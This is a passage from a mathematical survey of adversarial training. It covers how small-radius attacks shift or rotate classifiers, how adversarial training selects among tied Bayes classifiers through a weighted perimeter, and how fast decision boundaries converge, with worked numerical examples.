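The wheat data also show that a jump between interpolators can help or harm accuracy on new data. With 1,000 genome positions, the interpolator with the smallest ℓ2 norm predicted better than the one with the smallest ℓ1 norm, but with many more positions the order reversed. A weak ℓ∞ adversary moves the solution from the minimum-ℓ2 interpolator to the minimum-ℓ1 one, so it would have raised the test error with 1,000 positions and lowered it with many more.

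### Classifiers of any shape

When the classifier can be any region A, ties arise where both labels are equally likely. If such points fill a whole area, the boundary can run anywhere through it.

With the zero-one loss, which counts errors, the adversary gains only from correctly classified points within ε of the boundary. The adversarial penalty is the probability of such points. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray write it as ε times a "nonlocal" perimeter of A in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (2021). As ε shrinks, the vulnerable points form a thin band on each side of the boundary. If the two classes have continuous densities ρ_0 and ρ_1, each weighted by the frequency of its class, the nonlocal perimeter of a smooth region tends to

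Per(A) = ∫ over the boundary of A of (ρ_0 + ρ_1)

This is the length of the boundary (its area in three dimensions), with more weight where data are dense.

*Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* (Bungert and Stinson, 2022) proves that, for any sequence of radii going to zero, some subsequence of the adversarial classifiers converges to a Bayes classifier for which this weighted perimeter is smallest. Convergence means that the volume on which the adversarial and Bayes classifiers disagree goes to zero. The theorem covers Euclidean attacks on a bounded domain where the total density stays above a positive constant. It allows the densities to jump, and if both jump at the same place, the weight can depend on which side of the boundary each class lies.

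Their proof subtracts the lowest possible clean risk from the adversarial risk and divides by ε:

J_ε(A) = (R_0(A) − min R_0)/ε + Per_ε(A)

where Per_ε is the nonlocal perimeter. This does not change the minimisers. A region with any fixed excess of clean risk now has a value that grows without limit, while for a Bayes classifier the first term is zero and only the perimeter remains. To complete the argument, Bungert and Stinson need a least-perimeter Bayes classifier that suitable regions approximate very closely. The perimeters of these regions must converge to the right value, and the volume of disagreement must shrink faster than ε, or else the first term would not vanish. They call this a source condition. It holds if the classifier has a sufficiently smooth boundary and the densities are continuous.

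In one dimension, the perimeter is the sum of the total densities at the boundary points. Suppose label 0 is more likely below −1, label 1 is more likely above 1, and the two are equally likely in between. Every threshold between −1 and 1 is a clean minimiser. At a threshold t, the adversarial penalty is half the probability of the interval from t − ε to t + ε, so for small ε it is lower where the total density is lower. If the total density between −1 and 1 is lowest at 0.8, the adversarial threshold tends to 0.8 as ε goes to zero, even if ordinary training put it at −0.9.

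In two dimensions, suppose the inputs are uniform on a unit square and the two labels are equally likely inside a vertical strip through the middle. A zigzag boundary of length 3 through the strip has the same clean risk as a straight vertical one of length 1, but about three times the adversarial penalty at small radii. Adversarial training with a small radius therefore favours the straight boundary, though all vertical lines well inside the strip remain tied. Bungert and Schmitt (2026) also point out in *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation* that adversarial minimisers need not be unique. Morris and colleagues prove how fast adversarial classifiers approach the Bayes classifier when it is unique.

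### Two-layer networks trained on finite data

These selection results concern arbitrary regions and unlimited data. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, prove a version for neural networks and finite samples. They consider networks with one hidden layer of m units,

f(x) = b_0 + Σ_j a_j max(0, w_j·x + b_j)

and minimise

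(average clean loss) + (average output change) + λ · ½ Σ_j (a_j² + ‖w_j‖₂²)

The output change of an example is the most the adversary can raise f (for label 0) or lower f (for label 1) by moving the input at most ε. The last term is weight decay on all parameters except the biases b_j.

As the number of examples n grows, the width m must grow and the radius ε and the weight decay λ must shrink, at linked rates:

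- (log n)^(3/2)/(ε√n) → 0, so the radius shrinks more slowly than 1/√n.
- 1/(ε√m) → 0, so the width grows faster than 1/ε².
- λ/ε → α for some positive, finite α, so the weight decay stays in proportion to the radius.

One permitted choice is m = n and ε = λ = n^(−1/3), with α = 1. For a million examples this gives ε = 0.01, but the first expression, which must tend to zero, is still about 5. It falls below 1 only when n is well above a trillion. The theorem is therefore a result about the limit and gives no guarantee at ordinary sample sizes.

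Under these conditions, a subsequence of the trained networks converges to a function that minimises

∫ ‖∇f(x)‖∗ (ρ_0(x) + ρ_1(x)) dx + α[f]

among the functions with the lowest clean risk on the full distribution. Here [f], the Barron semi-norm, is the smallest amount of weight decay with which a two-layer network of any width, even infinite, can represent f. The competing functions are those for which [f] is finite, and Lunk and colleagues assume that at least one of them attains the lowest clean risk. When weight decay dominates the radius, so that α is infinite, training essentially selects the function with the smallest [f]. An adversary of comparable strength shifts the choice towards functions with small input gradients. For an ℓ∞ attack the integral contains the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, which favours functions that depend on few inputs at each point.

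The number of clean minimisers depends on the loss. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is strictly convex in f, so at most one function minimises the clean risk on the full distribution. The theorem then shows only that the networks converge to that function. With the absolute loss |f − y|, a clean minimiser must be 0 wherever label 0 is more likely and 1 wherever label 1 is more likely. Functions with finite [f] cannot jump from 0 to 1, so a minimiser exists only if a strip where both labels are equally likely separates the two areas. Inside the strip f can rise from 0 to 1 in many ways, and the adversary selects among the resulting minimisers.

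The objective of Lunk and colleagues also differs from adversarial training. It penalises the change in the output f, whereas in adversarial training the adversary raises the loss. The two agree for the zero-one loss, and for the absolute loss as long as the outputs stay between 0 and 1, but they can differ greatly for cross-entropy. Suppose an example with label 1 has f = 5, so the model is already confident and correct, and the adversary can lower f by 0.1. The loss rises by only 0.0007, but the penalty is 0.1, about 140 times as much. Lunk and colleagues report very similar experimental results from the two objectives, but they have no proof for adversarial training itself. They expect its regulariser to contain the input gradient of the loss instead of the input gradient of f, which would make the regulariser the same average G that determines the first-order shift.

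## Linear classification: rotation and unbounded weights

When a linear classifier can separate the data perfectly, logistic regression has no finite minimiser, so the parameter distance between the clean and adversarial minimisers is undefined. The direction of the weights still converges during training, and adversarial perturbations can rotate it.

### Weights that grow without limit

Take two training inputs, +1 with label +1 and −1 with label −1, and a model with one weight w and no intercept. Both examples have the signed score w, and the adversary lowers it to w − ε|w|. The adversarial risk is therefore

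log(1 + exp(−w + ε|w|))

If ε is below 1, a positive w keeps a signed score of (1 − ε)w, and the risk falls towards zero as w grows but never reaches zero. If ε is above 1, the adversary can make any non-zero w misclassify both examples, so the minimiser is w = 0.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, prove the general version for the exponential loss, which behaves like the logistic loss at high scores. The threshold is the largest margin, in the attack norm, that any linear classifier achieves on the training data. Below it the adversarial risk has no finite minimiser. Above it there is one, and it also minimises the clean risk plus some multiple of the dual norm ‖w‖∗. (They state that this minimiser is unique, but under an ℓ∞ attack two identical features can share their weight in many ways.)

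The weights need not drop to zero at the threshold. If the inputs are 1 and 3, both with label +1, the largest margin is 1. At ε = 1.5 the adversary can push the nearer example across the boundary but not the farther one, and the logistic minimiser is w = 0.91. The minimiser reaches zero at ε = 2. In general, all weights are zero once ε is at least the attack norm of the average of y_i x_i. This follows from comparing slopes at zero, as in regression.

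Weight decay makes both minimisers finite at every radius. In the example with inputs +1 and −1, adding 0.005w² to both risks gives these minimisers:

| ε | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | 3.36 | 4.59 | 4.01 | 0 |

A moderate adversary makes the weight w larger, because the attack shrinks the score and a larger weight restores part of it. But the sign of w determines every predicted label, so the classifier is the same at every attack radius below 1. How far the weight moves also depends on the strength of the weight decay, which is arbitrary. For separable data, it is therefore more useful to measure the angle between the weight vectors from standard and adversarial training.

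### The direction that gradient descent approaches

With several features, many directions separate the classes, and the training algorithm determines which one the weights follow. Gradient descent on the clean risk approaches the direction with the largest ℓ2 margin, which is also the solution of a support vector machine. Li and colleagues extend this to adversarial training. For any radius below the threshold, the weights approach the direction that maximises

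min over i of y_i(w·x_i) − ε‖w‖∗, over all w with ‖w‖₂ = 1

As the weights grow, the examples with the lowest attacked scores dominate the loss. Each gradient step then adds a positive combination of the vectors y_i x_i − εs for those examples, where s is the gradient of the dual norm. The limiting direction must also be such a combination, which is the optimality condition for the maximum above. As weight decay goes to zero, training with it leads to the same direction, again because the lowest scores dominate.

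Under an ℓ2 attack, the dual norm is also ℓ2, so the subtracted term equals ε for every unit vector. Subtracting this constant does not change which unit vector is best, so the limiting direction is the same with and without the adversary.

An ℓ∞ attack subtracts ε‖w‖₁, which differs between unit vectors. Suppose the training inputs are (2, 1) with label +1 and (−2, −1) with label −1. For non-negative weights the expression to maximise is

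(2 − ε)w_1 + (1 − ε)w_2

The best unit vector points along (2 − ε, 1 − ε), with any negative entry set to zero. This direction is 1.2° from the clean one at ε = 0.1 and 8° from it at ε = 0.5. From ε = 1 to the threshold at 2, the classifier uses only the first feature and has turned by 27°. If inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, a turn of 8° changes the predicted label of about 5% of them, and a turn of 27° changes 15%.

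In classification, the weights rotate gradually as the radius ε grows, whereas in regression an ℓ∞ adversary of any positive radius moved the weights for the same input (2, 1) all the way to the first feature. The direction gradient descent finds in classification depends on both the ℓ2 norm of the weights and ε times their ℓ1 norm, and the ℓ2 norm matters more when ε is small.

The clean direction also remains a solution for much of this range. Its ℓ∞ margin is 5/3, so scaling up the clean weights drives the adversarial risk to zero for any ε below 5/3. The adversarial direction's only advantage there is that it reaches the same risk with smaller weights. At ε = 1, its score under attack is 1 per unit of weight length, compared with 0.89 for the clean direction. The rotation therefore depends on gradient descent, or on weight decay, as well as on the adversarial risk.

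For some datasets, an ℓ∞ attack does not rotate the best direction at all. Li and colleagues ran an experiment on four points whose signed inputs y_i x_i are (−0.5, 1), (0.5, 1), (0.75, 1) and (2, 1). The best clean direction is (0, 1). Tilting it either way lowers the smallest score and raises the ℓ1 norm, so (0, 1) is still best at ε = 0.5.

### Attack norm and training geometry

The ℓ2 norm comes from using gradient descent, and other algorithms lead to other norms. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, 2024) studies steepest descent, where each step goes in the direction that lowers the loss fastest for its length in a chosen norm. The ℓ2 norm gives gradient descent, the ℓ1 norm gives coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, and the ℓ∞ norm gives sign descent, which changes all weights by the same amount. The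 paper proves that, with infinitesimally small steps, the weights approach a direction that maximises the same expression as before, but over weights of unit length in the chosen norm.

If the training norm is the dual norm of the attack, the adversary subtracts the same amount from every candidate and the classifier does not turn. Gradient descent matches ℓ2 attacks in this way, and coordinate descent matches ℓ∞ attacks. For the points ±(2, 1) under an ℓ∞ attack, the three algorithms approach these directions:

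| Training algorithm | ε = 0 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1.5 | Turn at ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (2, 1) | (3, 1) | (1, 0) | 27° |
| Coordinate descent | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0° |
| Sign descent | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 45° |

The direction of the weights learned by sign descent jumps by 45° as ε passes 1, because the second feature then does more harm than good under attack. Until that point, reducing its weight has no benefit under the ℓ∞ norm.

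Equivalently, the algorithm minimises the training norm plus λ times the dual norm of the attack, subject to every clean signed score being at least 1. The factor λ grows with ε, so the dual norm gradually outweighs the training norm in determining the solution.

Tsilivis and colleagues call the harm from a mismatch the price of implicit bias. They trained linear classifiers on simulated Gaussian data with 512 features. Without an adversary, gradient descent and coordinate descent generalised about equally well. Under an ℓ∞ attack, gradient descent had the larger gap between robust accuracy on training data and on new data. Rewriting each weight as a difference of two squares and running gradient descent on the new parameters reduced the gap, although the model could still represent the same classifiers.

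However, a matching norm does not guarantee better accuracy. Tsilivis and colleagues compare bounds on the robust error for training with small ℓ1 and small ℓ2 norms under an ℓ∞ attack. If the ideal classifier and the inputs are both sparse, the two bounds are similar at ε = 0, but the ℓ2 bound gains a term that grows with ε and the dimension. If the inputs are sparse but the ideal classifier uses every feature, the ℓ2 bound is better even under attack.

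### How long the turn takes

Training only reaches its limiting direction if it runs forever, and it can approach that direction very slowly. After T steps of clean gradient descent, the error in the direction shrinks like 1/log T. Li and colleagues prove that ℓ2 adversarial training can reduce it like 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors, if the attack radius is just below the margin and is set closer to it for longer runs. The attacked scores then stay low, so the gradients stay large and the weights grow much faster. *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Charles, Rajput and colleagues, 2019) similarly shows that adversarial training reaches a large margin in polynomially many steps, where clean gradient descent may need exponentially many. Clean and ℓ2 adversarial training can therefore give different directions after the same number of steps, even though they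 share a limit, because the clean run is further from it.

Li and colleagues' proof for ℓ∞ attacks requires step sizes that shrink exponentially with the square root of the dimension, which nobody uses in practice. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) removes this restriction for logistic regression. With any constant step size, the weights approach the same robust direction, and after t steps the error is at most of order (log log t)/log t.

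They use an example to show that this rate is the best possible. It has two inputs, (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5), both with label +1, and an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.25. The clean direction is (2, 1) and the adversarial one is (1, 0), so the full turn is again 27°. The leading term of the error is still 0.19, or about 11°, after a million steps, and 7° after a trillion. Measuring the rotation at the end of a realistic run would therefore underestimate it.

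The loss can also fall slowly. In clean logistic regression on separable data, a large step size tuned to the number of steps T reduces the loss roughly as 1/T². Feng and Paudice prove that no constant step size gives a comparable guarantee under an ℓ∞ attack. For every T above 64/ε, they construct a dataset on which the adversarial loss after T steps exceeds a positive constant that depends only on ε. If training continues indefinitely, the loss also rises again infinitely often.

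The dataset is a single example with one feature of size 2 and q² features of size 1/q, where q = 4T². Each weak feature is smaller than ε, so its weight should be zero, but gradient descent with a constant step size keeps overshooting zero and flipping the weight's sign. Although each of these weights is small, there are so many that the adversary gains more from their combined ℓ1 norm than the classifier gains from the strong feature. This construction is extreme, with 1.6 billion weak features for T = 100. A small ε can also turn the classifier in a milder version with 10,000 weak features of size 0.01. Their combined ℓ2 length is 1, so the clean direction is 27° from the strong feature's axis. An ℓ∞ adversary with ε = 0.01 removes all of them and turns the classifier by the full 27°. For the points ±(2, 1), which have a single weak feature, the same turn required ε = 1.

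### Many features and a small radius

Dimension has the same effect when the classes overlap and the minimisers are finite. Suppose two equally common classes have normally distributed inputs with identity covariance and means μ and −μ. The signed score of a classifier w is then normal with mean w·μ and standard deviation ‖w‖₂, and an ℓ∞ adversary lowers it by ε‖w‖₁. The adversarial error is smallest when

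(w·μ − ε‖w‖₁)/‖w‖₂

is largest. This is the problem from the points ±(2, 1), with μ in place of the input. Its solution moves each entry of μ towards zero by ε and stops at zero, a rule known as soft-thresholding. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, derive it for ℓ∞ attacks.

Let μ have one entry of 1 and a hundred entries of 0.1. The hundred weak entries have a combined length of 1, so the clean direction is 45° from the axis of the strong feature. At ε = 0.1 the weak entries all fall to zero while the strong one falls to 0.9, so the classifier turns by 45°. It turns by 17° at ε = 0.05 and by 3° at ε = 0.01. With 10,000 weak entries of 0.01 instead, a radius of 0.01 is enough to turn the classifier by 45°.

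The rotation at ε = 0.1 raises the clean error from 7.9% to 15.9% and lowers the adversarial error from 26.2% to 18.4%. *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity* (2022) analyses the case of several equally strong features and several equally weak ones. It finds that when ε lies between the two strengths, the best robust linear classifier weights the strong features equally and ignores the weak ones.

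Even in high dimension, adversarial training does not rotate the classifier if all features are equally strong. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, compare a mean whose d entries all equal 6/√d with a mean that has a single non-zero entry of 6. In both cases the clean error is about one in a billion. As ε rises to 6/√d, soft-thresholding shrinks all entries of the spread-out mean equally, so the classifier's direction stays fixed until the vector reaches zero. At that radius no classifier does better than guessing. When d = 10,000, the radius is 0.06, which barely changes the error or the classifier for the concentrated mean.

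Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, bound the clean error of adversarially trained classifiers that have far more features than examples. Their bound contains the difference ‖μ‖₂² − 4ε‖μ‖∗ and worsens as this difference shrinks. If the mean μ has d equal entries m, the second term is 4ε/(m√d) times the first under an ℓ2 attack. Under an ℓp attack with very large p, the ratio is close to 4ε/m, so even a small ε matters once it is comparable to one entry of the mean.

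How far the classifier turns also depends on the covariance Σ. Dan and colleagues give the best robust direction for any Σ and any attack norm as Σ⁻¹(μ − z), where z is the point of the attack ball closest to μ, with distance measured relative to Σ. If Σ is the identity, an ℓ2 attack shortens μ without turning it. If instead μ = (1, 0.1) and the two features are independent with standard deviations 1 and 0.1, the features are equally informative, but the clean classifier gives the second ten times the weight because it varies on a smaller scale. An ℓ2 adversary with ε = 0.1 reduces that ratio to 1.6, which turns the classifier by 26°.

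When one class is more common, an ℓ2 attack also moves the intercept. For identity covariance, Dobriban and colleagues show that the optimal threshold along μ is proportional to 1/(‖μ‖₂ − ε). If ‖μ‖₂ = 1 and 90% of examples belong to the positive class, an attack with ε = 0.5 moves the threshold from −1.1 to −2.2 without changing the direction.

### The model of many weak features

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) used a model of this kind to argue that robustness and clean accuracy can conflict even with unlimited data. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability p, say 0.95, and −y otherwise. There are also d weak features, which are independent and normal with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is a small multiple of 1/√d. Each weak feature barely predicts the label on its own, but their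 average predicts it almost perfectly.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that, when η = 4/√d, a linear support vector machine trained on clean data is more than 99% accurate, but an ℓ∞ adversary with ε = 2η reduces its accuracy to below 1%. This adversary can make every weak feature look as if it came from the other class. Adversarial training gives the weak features zero weight, so the classifier has accuracy p both without an attack and under any attack of radius below 1. Their argument for zero weights already works at ε = η, where the attack reduces the mean of each weak feature to zero.

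For logistic regression, we can calculate the rotation exactly. The clean minimiser gives the strong feature the weight log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 and each weak feature the weight 2η. The vector of weak weights has length 8, so the minimiser lies 70° from the axis of the strong feature. For d = 10,000, training against an adversary with ε = 0.04 sets all the weak weights to zero, which rotates the classifier by 70° and reduces its clean accuracy from above 99.99% to 95%.

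Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in real images when they trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens. The clean classifier gave weight even to pixels that barely correlate with the label, while the one trained against an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.2 gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. Ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels produced a more robust classifier than adversarial training did. So in this task the choice of features accounted for most of the robustness, as soft-thresholding would suggest.

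### Does the conflict come from the linear model?

A richer class of classifiers would not help in the data model of Tsipras and colleagues. They prove that any classifier with clean accuracy 1 − a has adversarial accuracy of at most ap/(1 − p) when ε is at least 2η. With p = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate on clean data is at most 19% accurate under attack. A richer class would not help with Gaussian classes of equal covariance and equal frequency either. Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) prove in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* that a linear classifier is optimal among all classifiers for such data against norm-bounded attacks.

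Changing the distribution of the weak features reverses the conclusion. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) replaces the Gaussian features with features that equal y with probability 0.51 and −y with probability 0.49. With 40,000 of them, the sign of their sum is wrong about 3 times in 100,000. An ℓ∞ adversary with ε = 0.5 can change the sum by 20,000, but the average size of the sum is only 800, so the attack almost always succeeds. Nakkiran proves that every linear classifier has an adversarial error above a positive constant, which works out to about 11% for this radius. A classifier that relies on a single feature is wrong 49% of the time even without an attack.

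A simple non-linear classifier avoids the problem by rounding each feature to +1 or −1 before adding them up. Rounding undoes any shift smaller than 1, so the adversarial error equals the clean error. Rounding leaves unperturbed inputs unchanged, so the classifier gives them the same labels as the sum without rounding. If the model class includes rounding, the displacement in predictions on clean data is therefore zero.

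The two models differ in whether a small shift can hide a feature's original value. When the adversary moves a Gaussian feature by 2η, it looks just like a feature from the other class, so no classifier can detect the change. In the other model, a feature moved from +1 to 0.5 can still be recognised as +1.

Nakkiran also constructs a harder case, where a robust classifier exists but takes exponentially long to compute. The input contains a random string of bits and one extra feature that encodes the label at a scale of ε. The label is a function of the bits that no fast algorithm can predict better than by guessing. A clean classifier can read the extra feature, but an adversary can erase it. A robust classifier therefore has to compute the function from the bits, so no fast classifier is robust. The clean and robust classifiers are both perfectly accurate on clean data, so they tie for the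 lowest clean risk, but the robust one has lower adversarial risk.

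## Decision boundaries when any classifier is allowed

If the classifier may be any region of input space, the displacement of the boundary depends only on the data distribution, the attack norm and the radius. With the zero-one loss and unlimited data, we can measure this displacement by the Hausdorff distance between the best region under attack, A_ε, and the Bayes classifier, A_0 (label 1 inside, label 0 outside). As before, ρ_0 and ρ_1 are the densities of the two classes, each weighted by its class frequency, and ρ is their sum.

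### Two Gaussian classes on a line

Pydi and Jog find the lowest adversarial error by matching points of class 0 with points of class 1 that lie at most 2ε away. The adversary can move both points in a pair to their midpoint, where any classifier gets one of them wrong. If the classes are equally frequent, the lowest adversarial error is half the largest share of each class that such pairs can cover. Pydi and Jog guess an optimal region, then prove it is optimal by constructing a matching that gives the same error.

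For equal-variance normal classes, the midpoint between the means stays the best threshold until ε reaches half the distance between them. At that radius, shifting one class by 2ε gives the other, so each point in one class can be paired with a point 2ε away in the other, and no classifier exceeds 50% accuracy under attack. At larger radii, a constant classifier, which has no decision boundary, is optimal, and the midpoint threshold does worse than guessing.

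With equal means and unequal variances, the boundary moves at once. Suppose that both classes have mean 0, that class 0 has standard deviation 2 and density f, and that class 1 has standard deviation 1 and density g. The Bayes classifier gives label 1 to the interval from −m to m, where f(m) = g(m), so m = 1.360. Under attack the end of the interval solves

f(m + ε) = g(m − ε)

If we move the end outwards a little, the adversary can now get the class 0 points at m + ε misclassified but can no longer do so for the class 1 points at m − ε. At the optimum, these two effects must balance. The solution at ε = 0.1 is m = 1.533. As ε increases from 0, the boundary initially moves 5/3 times as fast as ε, and it reaches 3.57 at ε = 1. The move at ε = 0.1 raises the clean error from 33.9% to 34.1% and lowers the adversarial error from 37.1% to 36.9%. The increase and decrease are nearly equal, as with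 smooth losses at small radii.

García Trillos and Murray (2020), in *Adversarial Classification*, turn the balance condition into a differential equation for each boundary point. For a right-hand end b of a label 1 interval, the initial rate is

db/dε = −(ρ_0′ + ρ_1′)/(ρ_0′ − ρ_1′)

The numerator is the slope of the total density, so the boundary moves towards sparser data, where the adversary can attack fewer points. The formula is again the first-order shift −εH⁻¹g. Here H is the slope difference in the denominator, which is the curvature of the clean risk with respect to b, and εg is the slope of the penalty, which is about ερ(b).

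The boundary initially moves faster than ε if both densities slope the same way there, and more slowly if one rises while the other falls. Both cases occur in one of García Trillos and Murray's examples, where class 1 is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, class 0 is normal with mean 2 and standard deviation 2, and the Bayes boundaries are at −2.57 and 1.24. Both densities rise at the left boundary, which initially moves outwards 2.6 times as fast as ε. The right boundary lies between the two means, where one density falls and the other rises, and it initially moves outwards 0.73 times as fast as ε.

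*A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) gives conditions under which every boundary point of some adversarial minimiser lies within ε of the Bayes boundary. In one dimension, this holds if the inputs are uniform on an interval and the label probabilities vary continuously, crossing one half only finitely often. It also holds if the labels are noiseless and the inputs have a continuous, positive density on an interval. In either case, if the adversarial and Bayes classifiers each consist of M intervals and neither class density exceeds K, the adversarial classifier's clean error is at most 4εMK above the Bayes error.

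### Curvature in higher dimensions

In more than one dimension, the shape of the boundary also matters. Let ν be the outward direction at a boundary point x, and let κ_i be the curvatures there, which are positive where the region bulges outwards. For an ℓ2 attack and a smooth boundary, García Trillos and Murray obtain the condition

ρ_1(x − εν)·Π(1 − κ_i ε) = ρ_0(x + εν)·Π(1 + κ_i ε)

The products appear because a patch of curved boundary faces a larger patch at distance ε on its outer side than on its inner side. On a bulge, the adversary can therefore reach more class 0 points outside than class 1 points inside, and the optimal region retreats. The initial outward speed is

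v = −(∂ρ/∂ν + ρ·Σκ_i)/(∂ρ_0/∂ν − ∂ρ_1/∂ν)

(The paper prints the denominator with the opposite sign, but its derivation from a perimeter penalty gives the sign used here.) The curvature term resembles mean curvature flow, in which a surface moves at a speed proportional to its curvature, so that bumps flatten and small closed surfaces shrink. Adding ε times the density-weighted perimeter to the clean risk gives the same initial speed. The perimeter determines which Bayes classifier is selected when several tie, and how the boundary starts to move when there is only one.

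To isolate the effect of curvature, García Trillos and Murray take inputs uniform in a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, where a point at distance t from the centre has label 0 with probability t and label 1 otherwise. The Bayes classifier assigns label 1 inside the concentric ball of radius 1/2. Because the total density is constant, only curvature moves this boundary as ε increases from 0, and its radius initially shrinks at a rate of d − 1 per unit of ε. At ε = 0.01, the exact condition gives a radius of 0.490 in two dimensions and 0.382 in ten.

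In one dimension, García Trillos and Murray prove that the solution of their equation is a global minimiser of the adversarial risk for all small enough ε. They assume smooth densities that cross at finitely many points, and that the densities' slopes differ at each crossing. In higher dimensions, the result requires the flow to have a smooth solution, which they expect but do not prove.

### Densities that cross at a shallow angle

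The speed formula divides by the difference between the two densities' slopes, so the boundary moves far when the densities are nearly parallel where they cross. Suppose that inputs lie between −1 and 1 with total density 0.5 + 0.25x, and that label 1 is more likely to the right of zero. The table gives the exact distance the threshold moves for three choices of the difference ρ_1 − ρ_0.

| ρ_1 − ρ_0 | Shift at ε = 0.01 | Shift at ε = 0.0001 |
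|---|---|---|
| 0.25x | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 0.025x | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 0.25x³ | 0.215 | 0.046 |

In the last row, the slopes are equal at the crossing, so the clean risk has a quartic minimum and the shift is again proportional to the cube root of ε.

A shallow crossing also makes the boundary disappear at a smaller adversarial radius. In the second row, the best threshold has a clean error of 48.75%, compared with 50% for a constant classifier. A radius of about 0.027 is enough to cancel this advantage, and at larger radii a constant classifier has the lower adversarial risk.

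### How fast the region converges

Morris and colleagues prove bounds for every adversarial minimiser, for any attack norm and without assuming that A_ε has a smooth boundary. Inside a bounded window, they require the following non-degeneracy condition:

- Both densities are continuous, and near the Bayes boundary they are Lipschitz.
- The total density is positive.
- Near the boundary, |ρ_0 − ρ_1| is at least a constant c times the distance to it.

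The last requirement excludes the cubic crossing. Under these conditions, the Hausdorff distance between A_ε and A_0 is at most of order √ε if the Bayes boundary is Lipschitz, which permits corners. It is at most of order ε if the boundary has no corners and its direction changes at a bounded rate.

For attacks other than ℓ2, what counts as smooth depends on the norm. Under an ℓ∞ attack, a square with sides parallel to the axes counts as smooth because it is an ℓ∞ ball, so its corners don't worsen the rate.

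An earlier bound by Morris and Murray was of order ε^(1/(d+2)). In two dimensions at ε = 0.0001, ignoring constants, this gives 0.1, while the new rates give 0.01 and 0.0001. For an image with 3,072 pixel values, the earlier bound is 0.998 at ε = 0.01, so it guarantees almost nothing. The dimension affects only the constant in the new bounds. For smooth boundaries, the constant is typically proportional to d, which is consistent with the shrinking ball.

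### Why a distant boundary cannot be optimal

Morris and colleagues first sketch the argument for smooth boundaries and an ℓ2 attack. Let D be the distance from A_0 to the point of A_ε that lies farthest outside it. Because no nearby point of A_ε lies farther out, the boundary of A_ε cannot curve inwards there much more sharply than that of A_0, so the curvatures κ_i have a lower bound that does not depend on ε. The balance condition then implies that ρ_1/ρ_0 at this point is at least 1 − Cε for some constant C. Non-degeneracy implies that the same ratio is at most 1 − cD, after rescaling c. Together, these bounds give D ≤ (C/c)ε.

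This sketch assumes that A_ε has a smooth boundary, which nobody has proved in general. The full proof instead compares A_ε with the region left after removing a ball of radius r + ε centred at a point outside A_0. Every class 0 point within r of the centre is then safe, because no point labelled 1 remains within ε of it. However, class 1 points within r + 2ε of the centre may become vulnerable.

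To compare the gain with the loss, Morris and colleagues stretch the ball of radius r onto the ball of radius r + 2ε. This moves no point by more than 2ε and multiplies volumes by (1 + 2ε/r)^d, or about 1 + 2dε/r. Per unit of volume, removing the ball therefore saves at least

(ρ_0 − ρ_1) − (a term of order ε) − (a term of order dε/r)

If this is positive wherever the ball of radius r overlaps the points the adversary can move into A_ε, then A_ε is not optimal.

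For a Lipschitz boundary, the ball is centred on the farthest point and has radius r = D/2, so it stays outside A_0. Since ρ_0 − ρ_1 is then of order D, removal helps when D exceeds a multiple of dε/D, or equivalently a multiple of √(dε). An optimal region cannot extend farther than that. When the boundary is smooth, a ball of fixed radius fits outside A_0 and can just overlap the farthest part of A_ε. The term dε/D is then replaced by one of order dε, so D is also only of order dε. This improvement fails at a corner because a ball of fixed radius cannot reach into it.

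Swapping the labels gives the same bound for how far the label 0 region extends into A_0. These two bounds hold even if the Bayes boundary is irregular. The Lipschitz assumption is needed because a very thin spike of A_0 might vanish entirely under attack, leaving its tip far from any point of A_ε.

### What a corner costs

Let A_0 be a wedge with a right angle at its tip. Suppose that near the boundary the total density is 1 and the two densities differ by the distance to the boundary. Morris and colleagues approximate the adversarial risk by the clean risk plus ε times the perimeter, and round off the tip with a circular arc of radius r. The arc shortens the boundary by (2 − π/2)r, about 0.43r, which lowers the perimeter term by about 0.43εr. The region cut off has an area of order r², and the density difference there is of order r, so the clean risk rises by a multiple of r³, which integration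 shows to be about 0.0193r³.

The total is lowest at r = 2.7√ε, where the tip retreats by 1.1√ε. For ε = 0.0001, the tip retreats by about 0.011, over a hundred times the attack radius. The clean risk rises only in proportion to ε^1.5, because little data lies in the tip.

With the same densities, shrinking the radius of a disc from 1 to 1 − s reduces the perimeter penalty by 2πεs and increases the clean risk by about πs², so the best s is about ε. Morris and colleagues use these two examples to argue that their rates are the best possible. The argument is heuristic because it replaces the adversarial risk with an approximation and compares only rounded wedges or smaller discs.

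The same reasoning suggests an even slower rate where two boundaries cross. García Trillos and Murray give an example with four equal normal distributions in the plane, centred at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) for label 1 and at (1, −1) and (−1, 1) for label 0. The Bayes boundary consists of both axes. Near the origin the density difference is proportional to x_1x_2, so it is much smaller than the distance to the boundary, and non-degeneracy fails. Replacing the crossing with two separate curves at a scale r reduces the adversarial penalty by a multiple of εr and increases the ordinary risk by a multiple of r⁴. Balancing the two gives r of order ε^(1/3).

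### When the adversarial minimiser is not unique

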